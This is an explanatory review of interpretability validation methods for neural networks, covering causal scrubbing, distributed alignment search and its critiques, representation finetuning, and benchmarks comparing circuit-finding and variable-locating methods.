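Causal scrubbing is a strict test, but it can still miss errors in a hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports experiments on small hand-built programs, where the right explanation is known. In one experiment, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested all 24 orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a loss of 0, and the loss generally grew with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis.

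Other cases fooled the method. Suppose that the task is to add up a list whose last number is always 1 or −1, and that the program gives the right sum plus 2. Its average error is 2. A false hypothesis holds that the program ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces that number at random:

- In half of the runs, the replacement equals the original and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1. The sum drops by 2, which corrects the program's mistake, and the error is 0.
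- In a quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss. Random answers would have an average error of 6, so the program was doing far better than chance. This cancellation is possible because the program makes mistakes that scrubbing can correct. It is more likely in models that perform poorly, and the experiments do not show how often it happens in trained networks. Redwood researchers had begun to check the loss on each example separately, which would reveal the problem.

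Redwood's parenthesis experiment had a related fault. When the team divided one head's input into parts and resampled them separately, the more specific hypothesis scored 84 percent, compared with 77 percent for the vaguer one. Resampling the parts separately had diluted a signal that the hypothesis failed to explain. The team rejected the improvement as unjustified and suggested letting an adversary choose the most damaging replacements that a hypothesis permits. One Redwood author later noted that this kind of worst-case test is equivalent to letting the adversary add claims to the hypothesis.

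According to the original post, causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, or test a replacement if no other input in the dataset has the required property.

### The comparison with causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing closely resembles the interchange interventions that Geiger's group developed at Stanford. The main difference is that researchers using causal scrubbing make swaps only in the network, not in the simple model as well, and allow only swaps that should leave the output unchanged.

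Each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. In the network that adds three numbers, a hidden unit, L3, stores the sum of the first two. A false hypothesis holds that L3 stores all three numbers and that the output is their sum, although the last step also receives the original input. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing permits swaps only between inputs that agree on all three numbers, so the output doesn't change and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention exposes the error. When a researcher copies L3 from a run on [4, 5, 6] into a run on [1, 3, 5], the hypothesis predicts 15, but the network outputs 14.

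Causal scrubbing is stricter than swapping a whole node when information travels by several paths. Suppose a node stores the value 4, which matters, and a detail, 7, which does not. One path adds the detail to the output and another subtracts it, so the result is 4 + 7 − 7 = 4. Swapping the whole node changes the detail on both paths at once, so it still cancels, and a hypothesis that includes only the first value passes. Causal scrubbing can fill the two paths from different inputs. If the second input has the detail 2, the result is 4 + 7 − 2 = 9, and the hypothesis fails. It is debatable whether it should fail, since the detail never affects the output in normal use.

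The two methods also combine their results differently. Interchange intervention accuracy counts each swap as right or wrong, so errors can't cancel out as they can when causal scrubbing averages the loss.

Redwood's post did not cite Geiger's work. When a reader remarked on the similarity, someone replied that causal scrubbing was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. In another discussion, a co-author of the post wrote that the team had known Geiger's work well beforehand, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. This account came after the fact, but it is fairly credible because it admits carelessness. Anyone who relied on citations alone would have concluded that Redwood did not know of the Stanford method. The main influences Redwood did acknowledge were the indirect object project and work on "heuristic explanations" at the Alignment Research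 Center, another nonprofit, both of which it named as strong inspirations.

### Why few adopted it

Redwood made some effort to spread the method. An early draft of *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, invited readers to apply to REMIX, a Redwood programme where they could try the method. Redwood also provided code, teaching materials and computing resources for *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*.

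Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, judged in a later comment on the original post that the work had little influence on other people. He suspected three main reasons: the method was moderately annoying to implement; it made explanations look bad, so researchers had little incentive to get it working; and the field was not very interested in checking whether its explanations were faithful, and Redwood had not persuaded many people that a low score meant a serious fault.

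Other comments on the post fit the first two reasons, though some came from Redwood itself. When a reader asked for the code, Redwood advised writing one's own version, because the team's software was probably more trouble than it was worth. Redwood eventually released the code, but attribution patching needs only a few lines on top of standard software. Another commenter, who thought Shlegeris underestimated the method's influence, agreed that it had put people off because it often returned poor scores.

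The third, less certain reason is that academic researchers who worked on validation often built their own tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, for instance, offers statistical tests and software for checking published circuits. In two of the circuits tested, removing 20 percent of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

The commenter who disagreed with Shlegeris also listed several uses of the method. He had used it to check explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), and they held up quite well. Two others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles from Stephen Casper, and Erik Jenner was pursuing a related research programme. A researcher who co-wrote the paper on ACDC, the automated circuit search, said that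 causal scrubbing had inspired it. The method therefore had some influence, but the direct uses were on toy or very small models, and none was at a frontier lab.

### Too strict a test, or poor explanations?

Neel Nanda welcomed the method when it appeared but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a circuit. A Redwood author rejected this criticism in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. He argued that if a hypothesis implies that certain replacements are harmless, and they do harm, then the hypothesis is wrong in some respect. He regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses and wished he had said that it derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which people can then compare with the truth.

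This reply is logically sound, and the evidence mostly supports it. On induction heads, better explanations had much better scores, and the modular arithmetic results show that a good explanation of a small network can score well. The low scores therefore usually reflected real omissions in the explanations.

The critics have a better case about how serious the omissions were. Redwood Research admitted that it was inconsistent to permit only replacements that match exactly while being willing to accept explanations that did not preserve performance exactly. Small errors can also add up, so an explanation that is nearly right everywhere could score badly. In the parenthesis model, the third head checks up to 40 positions for a fault, and one misleading activation among 40 separate draws can reverse the answer.

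The authors came to doubt that they could interpret the scores. A few months after publication, one wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew what the numbers meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 percent, but at 20 or 50 percent he could not tell whether it was mostly right with minor gaps or too incomplete to be useful for making AI safe.

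Shlegeris drew the stronger conclusion that measures of faithfulness were unimportant, because nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and nobody was likely to. He valued causal scrubbing mainly for helping to convince Redwood to leave interpretability, and he advised researchers who work with model internals to judge their techniques by performance on practical tasks. The experiments on two small models and one circuit in GPT-2 Small are too narrow to establish his general claim, but they explain why the people best placed to promote the method stopped doing so.

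### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite causal scrubbing, mostly as background. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call it one of two popular ways to validate a circuit, along with interchange interventions, though it is used less than that suggests. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents it as a way to validate networks in biostatistics, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mentions it as a way to keep interventions within a model's normal range.

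*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) uses the name "causal scrubbing" for a much looser method than Redwood's algorithm. The paper studies networks that decode speech from brain activity while people speak aloud, mime or imagine speaking. To test whether a small region of activations is enough to transfer information between these modes, the researchers copied the region, such as 16 channels or a quarter of the time steps, from one mode into another and filled the rest with activations from a random example. This involves resampling, but no interpretation graph or recursive search for equivalent inputs.

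OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws on causal scrubbing but tests its circuits with mean ablation, which is less strict. The circuits are not fully faithful by Redwood's standard.

Resampling, the simplest step in causal scrubbing, is the most widely used part of the method. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Resampling has not displaced the older methods, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and mean ablation as a check, and lists resampling as another option. For resampling, it cites Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to activation patching and does not mention Redwood.

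## Distributed alignment search: a university method and who uses it

Distributed alignment search (DAS), like causal scrubbing, tests a hypothesis about how a network computes its answers. Causal scrubbing also requires the researcher to specify which component stores each variable in the hypothesis, whereas in DAS the researcher picks a layer and the method learns which directions in its activations play the variable's role. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University and the small Pr(Ai)²R group, introduced the method. Other university researchers took it up, but there is much weaker evidence that frontier labs use it.

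### Two problems with searching neuron by neuron

Before DAS, researchers looking for a variable in a network guessed which neurons held it, tried the swap, and moved on to the next guess. The number of possible guesses grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Geiger and colleagues tested 32 candidates in 31 seconds on a small network. At that rate, checking all of the about 600 million groups of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take 19 years, while DAS took just over eight minutes.

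The second problem is that the right group of neurons may not exist, because a network can spread a variable across neurons that also carry other variables. For example, a hypothetical network could answer "yes" when two conditions, p and q, are both true, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Its first neuron computes p − q, its second computes p + q, and it answers "yes" if the second neuron exceeds 1.5.

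| | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: p false, q true | −1 | 1 | No |
| Source: p true, q false | 1 | 1 | No |
| Expected after swapping in p: both true | 0 | 2 | Yes |

Copying the first neuron from the source into the base gives (1, 1), copying the second gives (−1, 1), and copying both gives (1, 1). The network outputs "no" each time, so it appears to have no variable p.

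p lies along a diagonal. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, (first + second)/√2, which depends only on p, and (second − first)/√2, which depends only on q. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1.41) and the source is (1.41, 0). Copying the first new coordinate from the source into the base gives (1.41, 1.41), which is (0, 2) in the original coordinates, and the network answers "yes".

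### Learning the rotation

DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose a causal model, one of its variables, a place in the network, and the number of rotated coordinates that the variable may occupy.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Swap the variable in the causal model and record its output, which serves as the label.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activation vectors. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the run finish.
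4. Adjust the rotation so that the network is more likely to give the labelled output. The network's own weights stay frozen.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps with the predicted result.

If b is the base activation, s is the source activation, and R is a matrix with one row for each direction to swap, the network continues from

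b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb).

The rows of R have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the method can turn the axes but not stretch them.

The diagonal example has only one angle, θ, to learn. After the swap, the second neuron's value is 1 + sin 2θ, which is 1 at 0 degrees, 1.64 at 20 degrees and 2, its maximum, at 45 degrees. Training on this pair therefore moves the angle towards 45 degrees. But any angle between 15 and 75 degrees produces the right answer, so one pair is weak evidence for a particular direction. Other pairs narrow the range. For example, if p and q are both true in the base and only p is true in the source, swapping p should change nothing, which rules out angles above 67.5 degrees.

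### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first used DAS on a small network that had learned hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects. They compared three causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA for each; chance is about 0.50. The last column gives the IIA for the unrotated alignment closest to the one DAS learned.

| Variables in the causal model | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Closest unrotated alignment |
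|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The network therefore appeared to compute the two comparisons, but in directions that did not match any group of neurons. A second search, limited to the directions for the first comparison, did not find the first object's identity (0.51), so the network had apparently stored the result of the comparison without the objects.

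The second experiment used BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, the task on which Stanford researchers had introduced interchange interventions in 2020. The causal model had one variable for whether the sentences contain "not" and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the closest unrotated alignment. This time, however, the variable for the relation between the words split almost perfectly (0.98) into two parts that encoded the words themselves, so BERT was storing the two words rather than their relation, despite the perfect IIA.

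These results warrant some caution because they are the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on training data. The printed scores for the neuron search are also identical to the last digit in the two experiments, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

### Boundless DAS and the price task

DAS still required the researcher to choose how many coordinates a variable occupies. For a vector with thousands of entries, trying every number is impractical. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the number learnable, and called the result Boundless DAS. Coordinate k receives a weight between 0 and 1,

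sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β),

where b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries and sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The weight determines how much of the source's value to mix in. The researchers reduce β during training, so that the soft edges become sharp and each coordinate ends up either swapped or left alone.

They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's LLaMA. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, and it answered correctly 85 percent of the time. The researchers wrote down four causal models that would solve the task:

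| What the causal model computes first | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Suppose the base question is whether $1.50 is between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source question is whether $9.50 is between $3.50 and $8.50. Both answers are no. But the source price is above its lower limit, so swapping in that variable from the source should make the model answer yes to the base question. Alpaca usually behaved as the first two causal models predicted. These two models don't conflict, because the second only adds a variable to the first.

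The result also held on new prompts. A rotation learned with one pair of limits scored 0.95 with another pair. Rotations for the two-limit model scored 0.83 both when irrelevant sentences came before the question and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". Even on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA reached 0.71, so Alpaca may have made the same comparisons and failed at a later step.

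These checks matter because a large network has many directions to search. In a LLaMA-sized network with random weights, Boundless DAS reached 69 percent, slightly above the 66 percent scored by always giving the most common answer. It could also find directions that made the random network output "dog" and "give". But the random network's score fell to zero on every robustness check.

### Working through a dormant pathway

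A direction can pass tests on new prompts even if the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, shows this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. The network's three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit carries x to the output.

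In a base run on 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and in a source run on 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit from the source run changes the base run's output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5 (0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1). The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. The swap uses the first unit's variation to activate the second. DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, so training can arrive at such a diagonal.

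To look for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and his co-authors used sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the layer 8 MLP contributes little. The researchers trained DAS to find one direction for this position in the MLP and another in the residual stream. They then tested both on sentences with new names and wording:

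| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

A fall of 100 percent leaves the model with no preference between the names. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the three main name-copying heads cannot read that part.

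The MLP direction had a sizeable effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the MLP had learned. They expect such directions to be common. An MLP in this model compresses 3,072 activations into 768, which leaves at least three quarters of its activation space disconnected from the output.

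The same reasoning applies to ROME, a method for editing facts in a model's weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits behaved almost like changes along a single direction, and these changes lost nearly all their effect without the disconnected part. A successful edit therefore does not show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends running DAS on the residual stream and supporting the results with other evidence about the mechanism.

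### The reply from Stanford

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". In their most effective argument, they apply the critics' test to the third unit of the tiny network, the one that actually carries x. Part of that unit's direction also counts as disconnected, because changes in the second and third units can cancel out. Without that part, the swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the correct direction fails the test.

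They also objected to the experiments. An IIA of 4.2 percent is so low that they would report it as a failure to find the variable. A large fall in the logit difference may not change any answers, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and his co-authors had trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, which risks overfitting.

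The critics had anticipated the point about the logit difference. Several components in GPT-2 Small often contribute to the same task, and if three of them each removed half of the difference, together they would reverse the answer.

The two groups agree about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they measured an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP. They also found the position spread across the attention heads of layer 8. No single head scored above zero, and the two most important heads together scored below 20 percent.

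The critics' main conclusion still holds after the reply. Changing a model's output by intervening along a learned direction does not establish that the model uses that direction. The results for the whole MLP and for random weights support this without the disputed test. The MLP could contain two real signals that always cancel, but the critics give good reasons to think this unlikely. The reply does establish that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test on its own, and that a normal DAS study would have discarded the MLP direction for its low score. But a high score is not a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (2026) reported false variables that scored well under linear maps slightly more flexible than the rotations DAS learns.

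### From explaining models to fine-tuning them

The swap at the centre of DAS also led to a training method. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation finetuning, keeps the DAS formula but learns the new values instead of taking them from a source input. For an activation h, its main version computes

h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh),

where training sets R, W and c, and the model's weights stay frozen. The training data are ordinary questions and answers, so the researcher does not need a causal model or counterfactual labels.

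The method used 15 to 65 times fewer trainable parameters than LoRA, a popular technique that learns small updates to a model's weights. On models with up to 13 billion parameters, it matched or beat the strongest alternatives in commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding. *ReFT* also tested the method on arithmetic but does not list it among these successes. Others have since extended the method, and *HEFT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning models for reasoning, mentions one version for training on data held in separate places and another for teaching several skills at once.

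In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), one of the inventors of DAS, lists better steering of language models among the improvements that interpretability has produced, and credits it to causal abstraction. ReFT supports this claim, because it takes its formula directly from DAS and works as a practical tool. But training an edit to improve answers does not test an explanation of the model, and the edit could work through a dormant pathway. Potts concedes that he cannot yet point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. To assess a model's risks in the near term, he would rely on adversarial tests of its behaviour.

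### Who uses DAS

Most of the clear evidence comes from universities. The Stanford group developed DAS, Boundless DAS and a public software library. Laird's *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024), a set of course notes from David Bau's lab, covers both methods and both sides of the dispute. Bau and Yonatan Belinkov helped create *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes DAS among its methods for locating variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in transformed coordinates. *ReFT* reports that Guerner and colleagues independently discovered the underlying operation in 2023.

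DAS reached the AI safety community within months. Makelov and Lange worked on their critique in SERI MATS, a research training programme where Nanda supervised them. The two sides were in close contact. Geiger helped write parts of the critique, and the Stanford group thanked all three critics for feedback on its reply.

The available evidence doesn't show whether frontier labs use DAS. Meta AI and Amazon helped fund the original paper, but that doesn't show that either company used the method. Makelov and his co-authors cite a 2023 study of multiple-choice questions, led by Tom Lieberum of Google DeepMind, as an example of subspace patching. This indicates that a lab patched chosen directions, but not that it found them with DAS. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as first identifying features and then tracing how they interact, and OpenAI's work on latent attribution also began with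 SAE features. Either company could still use DAS in other projects.

There is much stronger evidence that other methods have been adopted. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the startup Goodfire, the nonprofit EleutherAI and Decode replicated and extended work on attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation through its features. Goodfire and Anthropic also organised the 2025 meeting for which Potts wrote his essay, so a lack of contact with the Stanford group probably doesn't explain why either company would prefer other methods.

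### Do its requirements explain limited lab use?

Computing requirements are a weak explanation. Each alignment in the Alpaca study took about 1.5 hours on one GPU, and the whole study took about two weeks on 16, which a frontier lab could easily manage. Larger models need more computing, because the number of entries in a full rotation matrix is the square of the vector's length. Alpaca's matrix has 16.8 million entries, while that of a model with 176 billion parameters has about 205 million. Wu and colleagues considered the larger case feasible for one token at a time, but not for a whole layer. Researchers must also repeat the training for new variables and locations.

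The need for labelled data matters more, but only for some behaviours. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 examples for each causal model of the equality task, and the Alpaca study used 20,000 for training. The causal models computed the labels, so nobody had to write them by hand. This works for tasks about prices and matching shapes. For a behaviour such as flattery or deception, a researcher would first need a program that predicts what the language model should write after each swap.

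The data problem therefore stems largely from the need for a hypothesis, the most convincing of the three explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS with methods that propose an algorithm first and then search for it in the network. On the price task, all four proposed algorithms gave perfect answers, but only two matched Alpaca well, and DAS offers no way to generate a fifth. Wu and colleagues also tried mathematics, logic, coding and other problems on several open models, but mostly struggled to find any that the models solved well and that involved an intermediate step. Today's models are far more capable, which makes suitable tasks easier to find, but a lab looking for unexpected behaviour still may not know which variables to propose.

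Two researchers from the Stanford group have also worked on a method that needs no learned rotation or other additional training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits by applying gradient-based attribution to individual MLP neurons. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. They still accept the assumption that motivated DAS, that concepts need not line up with single neurons.

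## Controlled experiments: which methods work best

Frontier labs may have adopted attribution patching and largely passed over DAS because attribution patching works better. Testing this requires experiments that compare several methods on the same models and prompts, using the same measures. Such comparisons came late, partly because researchers first had to find out how much a single method's results depend on its settings.

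### One method, different settings

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated well-known patching experiments, changing one methodological choice at a time. Fred Zhang, of UC Berkeley, did the work as an intern at Google, and Nanda was an independent researcher.

Zhang and Nanda first compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. Causal tracing, the method behind the ROME fact edits, adds random noise to the vectors for a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". The alternative is to swap in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum". They tried both on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, patching five neighbouring MLPs at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, it was two to five times lower with swapping. Meng and colleagues had relied on this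 peak to argue that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts. Zhang and Nanda do not call the peak an illusion, and swapping gave the sharper result in some arithmetic tasks.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never normally enters. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name into the answer give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names keeps this pattern but exchanges their roles. With noise, the heads give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer these copying heads, they recovered all of the lost logit difference after a swap but only 49 percent after noise.

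The choice of measure also affects which heads patching detects. GPT-2 Small has two heads that push towards the wrong name. After a swap, the probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so patching in one of these heads can lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. One of the two heads caused a fall of only 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

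The results also depended on which names were corrupted. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name-copying heads when they corrupted the repeated name, but found all three with almost every technique when they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence. They recommend corrupting prompts by swapping tokens, measuring effects with the logit difference, and patching single layers before groups of layers. The largest model they tested had 6 billion parameters, and they copied activations only from clean runs into corrupted ones.

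### A benchmark for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes these choices in advance. It provides the prompts, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and a private test set. Its four tasks are indirect object identification (the John and Mary task), two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions in an easy and a hard set. Four of its five models are open: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The researchers trained the fifth to implement a circuit they already knew.

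One track tests how well a method finds circuits. A method ranks the model's connections, and the evaluators build circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 percent of them. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt. For each circuit,

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is a logit difference. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit 2.4 (invented numbers), faithfulness is 5.4 / 6 = 0.9. A circuit that leaves out harmful heads can exceed 1.

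The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and computes two scores from the curve. The performance ratio is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The model distance is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. The table gives some of the model distances. A dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

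| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, names | Llama, easy science | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between the two prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
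| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |

Attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall, though plain attribution patching was close behind and slightly better on hard science questions. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, even though attribution patching only approximates it. The researchers had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain the result. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, so it can miss what happens when many change together.

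These distances make all the leading methods look better than they are. The curve plots circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits that keep more than a fifth of the connections account for 80 percent of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 3 percent of the connections, and everything from there up, would still score 0.03. In a model with tens of thousands of connections, 3 percent is far more than a person can read through.

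### A benchmark for variables

In the other track, methods must locate where a network stores a variable from a simple causal model. This track adds a set of questions about cities to the four tasks. On every task except the John and Mary one, the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

DAS learns new directions for each variable. Its competitors start from ready-made units, either the plain entries of the activation vector (which *MIB* calls neurons) or features from public SAEs, and learn a mask that selects some of them. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table shows the average IIA across layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets:

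| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, multiple choice, Gemma | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Position of the answer, easy science, Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| A city's continent, Gemma | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| A city's country, Llama | 54 (61) | 52 (61) | 51 (55) | 48 (53) |
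| Carried digit in addition, Llama | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

DAS was the strongest method across the track, but it had an advantage over the SAEs because its directions are trained to maximise the score that the benchmark measures. The SAEs learned their features without any information about the task. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, because both used the same kind of learned mask. SAE features were usually worse than neurons, and where they were better, as for continents in Gemma, the margin was small.

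None of the methods produced convincing evidence of a carried digit. Researchers who later searched the same Llama model with rotations didn't find one either, so the model may not use that variable.

Inventors of both winning methods helped build the benchmark. Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS, was one of its three track leaders, and Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov, who had introduced the averaged-gradient method, also worked on it. The public data and open leaderboards make it easy for rivals to challenge the results.

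*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on the benchmark that drew four teams and ten methods. One team combined four ways of scoring connections, which raised the performance ratio on GPT-2's John and Mary task from 1.85 to 2.43. At that ratio the circuits do the task better than the full model, but this doesn't mean they explain the model. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This reduced the model distance slightly in several cases, but on Llama's multiple-choice questions the distance was 0.45, worse than the averaged-gradient baseline's 0.14. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner.

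On the variable track, one team added a non-linear step to the training of DAS. Average IIA for the three facts about cities in Llama rose from 58–75 percent to 70–84 percent, while IIA for the carried digit did not change. The organisers warn that flexible methods may find variables the model does not have, a problem that Sutter and colleagues had proved in general, and they ask for further checks.

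### Whether faithfulness picks the right circuit

Both tracks rank methods by a form of faithfulness, so the rankings depend on how reliable that measure is. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times per task and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on a separate test of recovery. Those figures come from resampling the activations outside the circuit. Using averages instead raised the error rate for the averaged-gradient method from 24 to 46 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit, likewise warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

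The description of a faithful circuit can also be wrong. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but rarely whether the explanation of what those components do is correct.

### Activations outside their normal range

All of these scores also depend on the assumption that a patched network still works in its usual way. Patching can violate that assumption even when the network normally produces each of the copied values. Suppose a model's activations are always at most 1 from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.

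*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a paper by Stanford researchers, reports that each of three kinds of intervention moved activations away from their natural distribution by more than natural samples differ from one another. The interventions were adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS.

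The shift is sometimes harmless, for example when later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved. A small network in the same paper shows how it can mislead. The network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, and B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B inputs changes the answer to "A", but only by activating unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism.

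As a partial remedy, the Stanford group trained DAS with an added penalty that pulls each patched activation towards natural ones with the same variable values. In the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier study of price comparisons, a mild penalty reduced the shift without lowering IIA. On artificial data, training with only a version of this penalty cut the shift from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99 percent. Alignments that caused smaller shifts also transferred better to new classes. But the researchers have no general way to tell a harmful shift from a harmless one, and a smaller shift may still activate a hidden pathway.

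### Hidden interactions

A patch that stays within the normal range can still give a misleading score, because its effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this dependence. They start from the interaction in mediation analysis, such as the 4 extra points that a student gained only by both taking the course and practising more.

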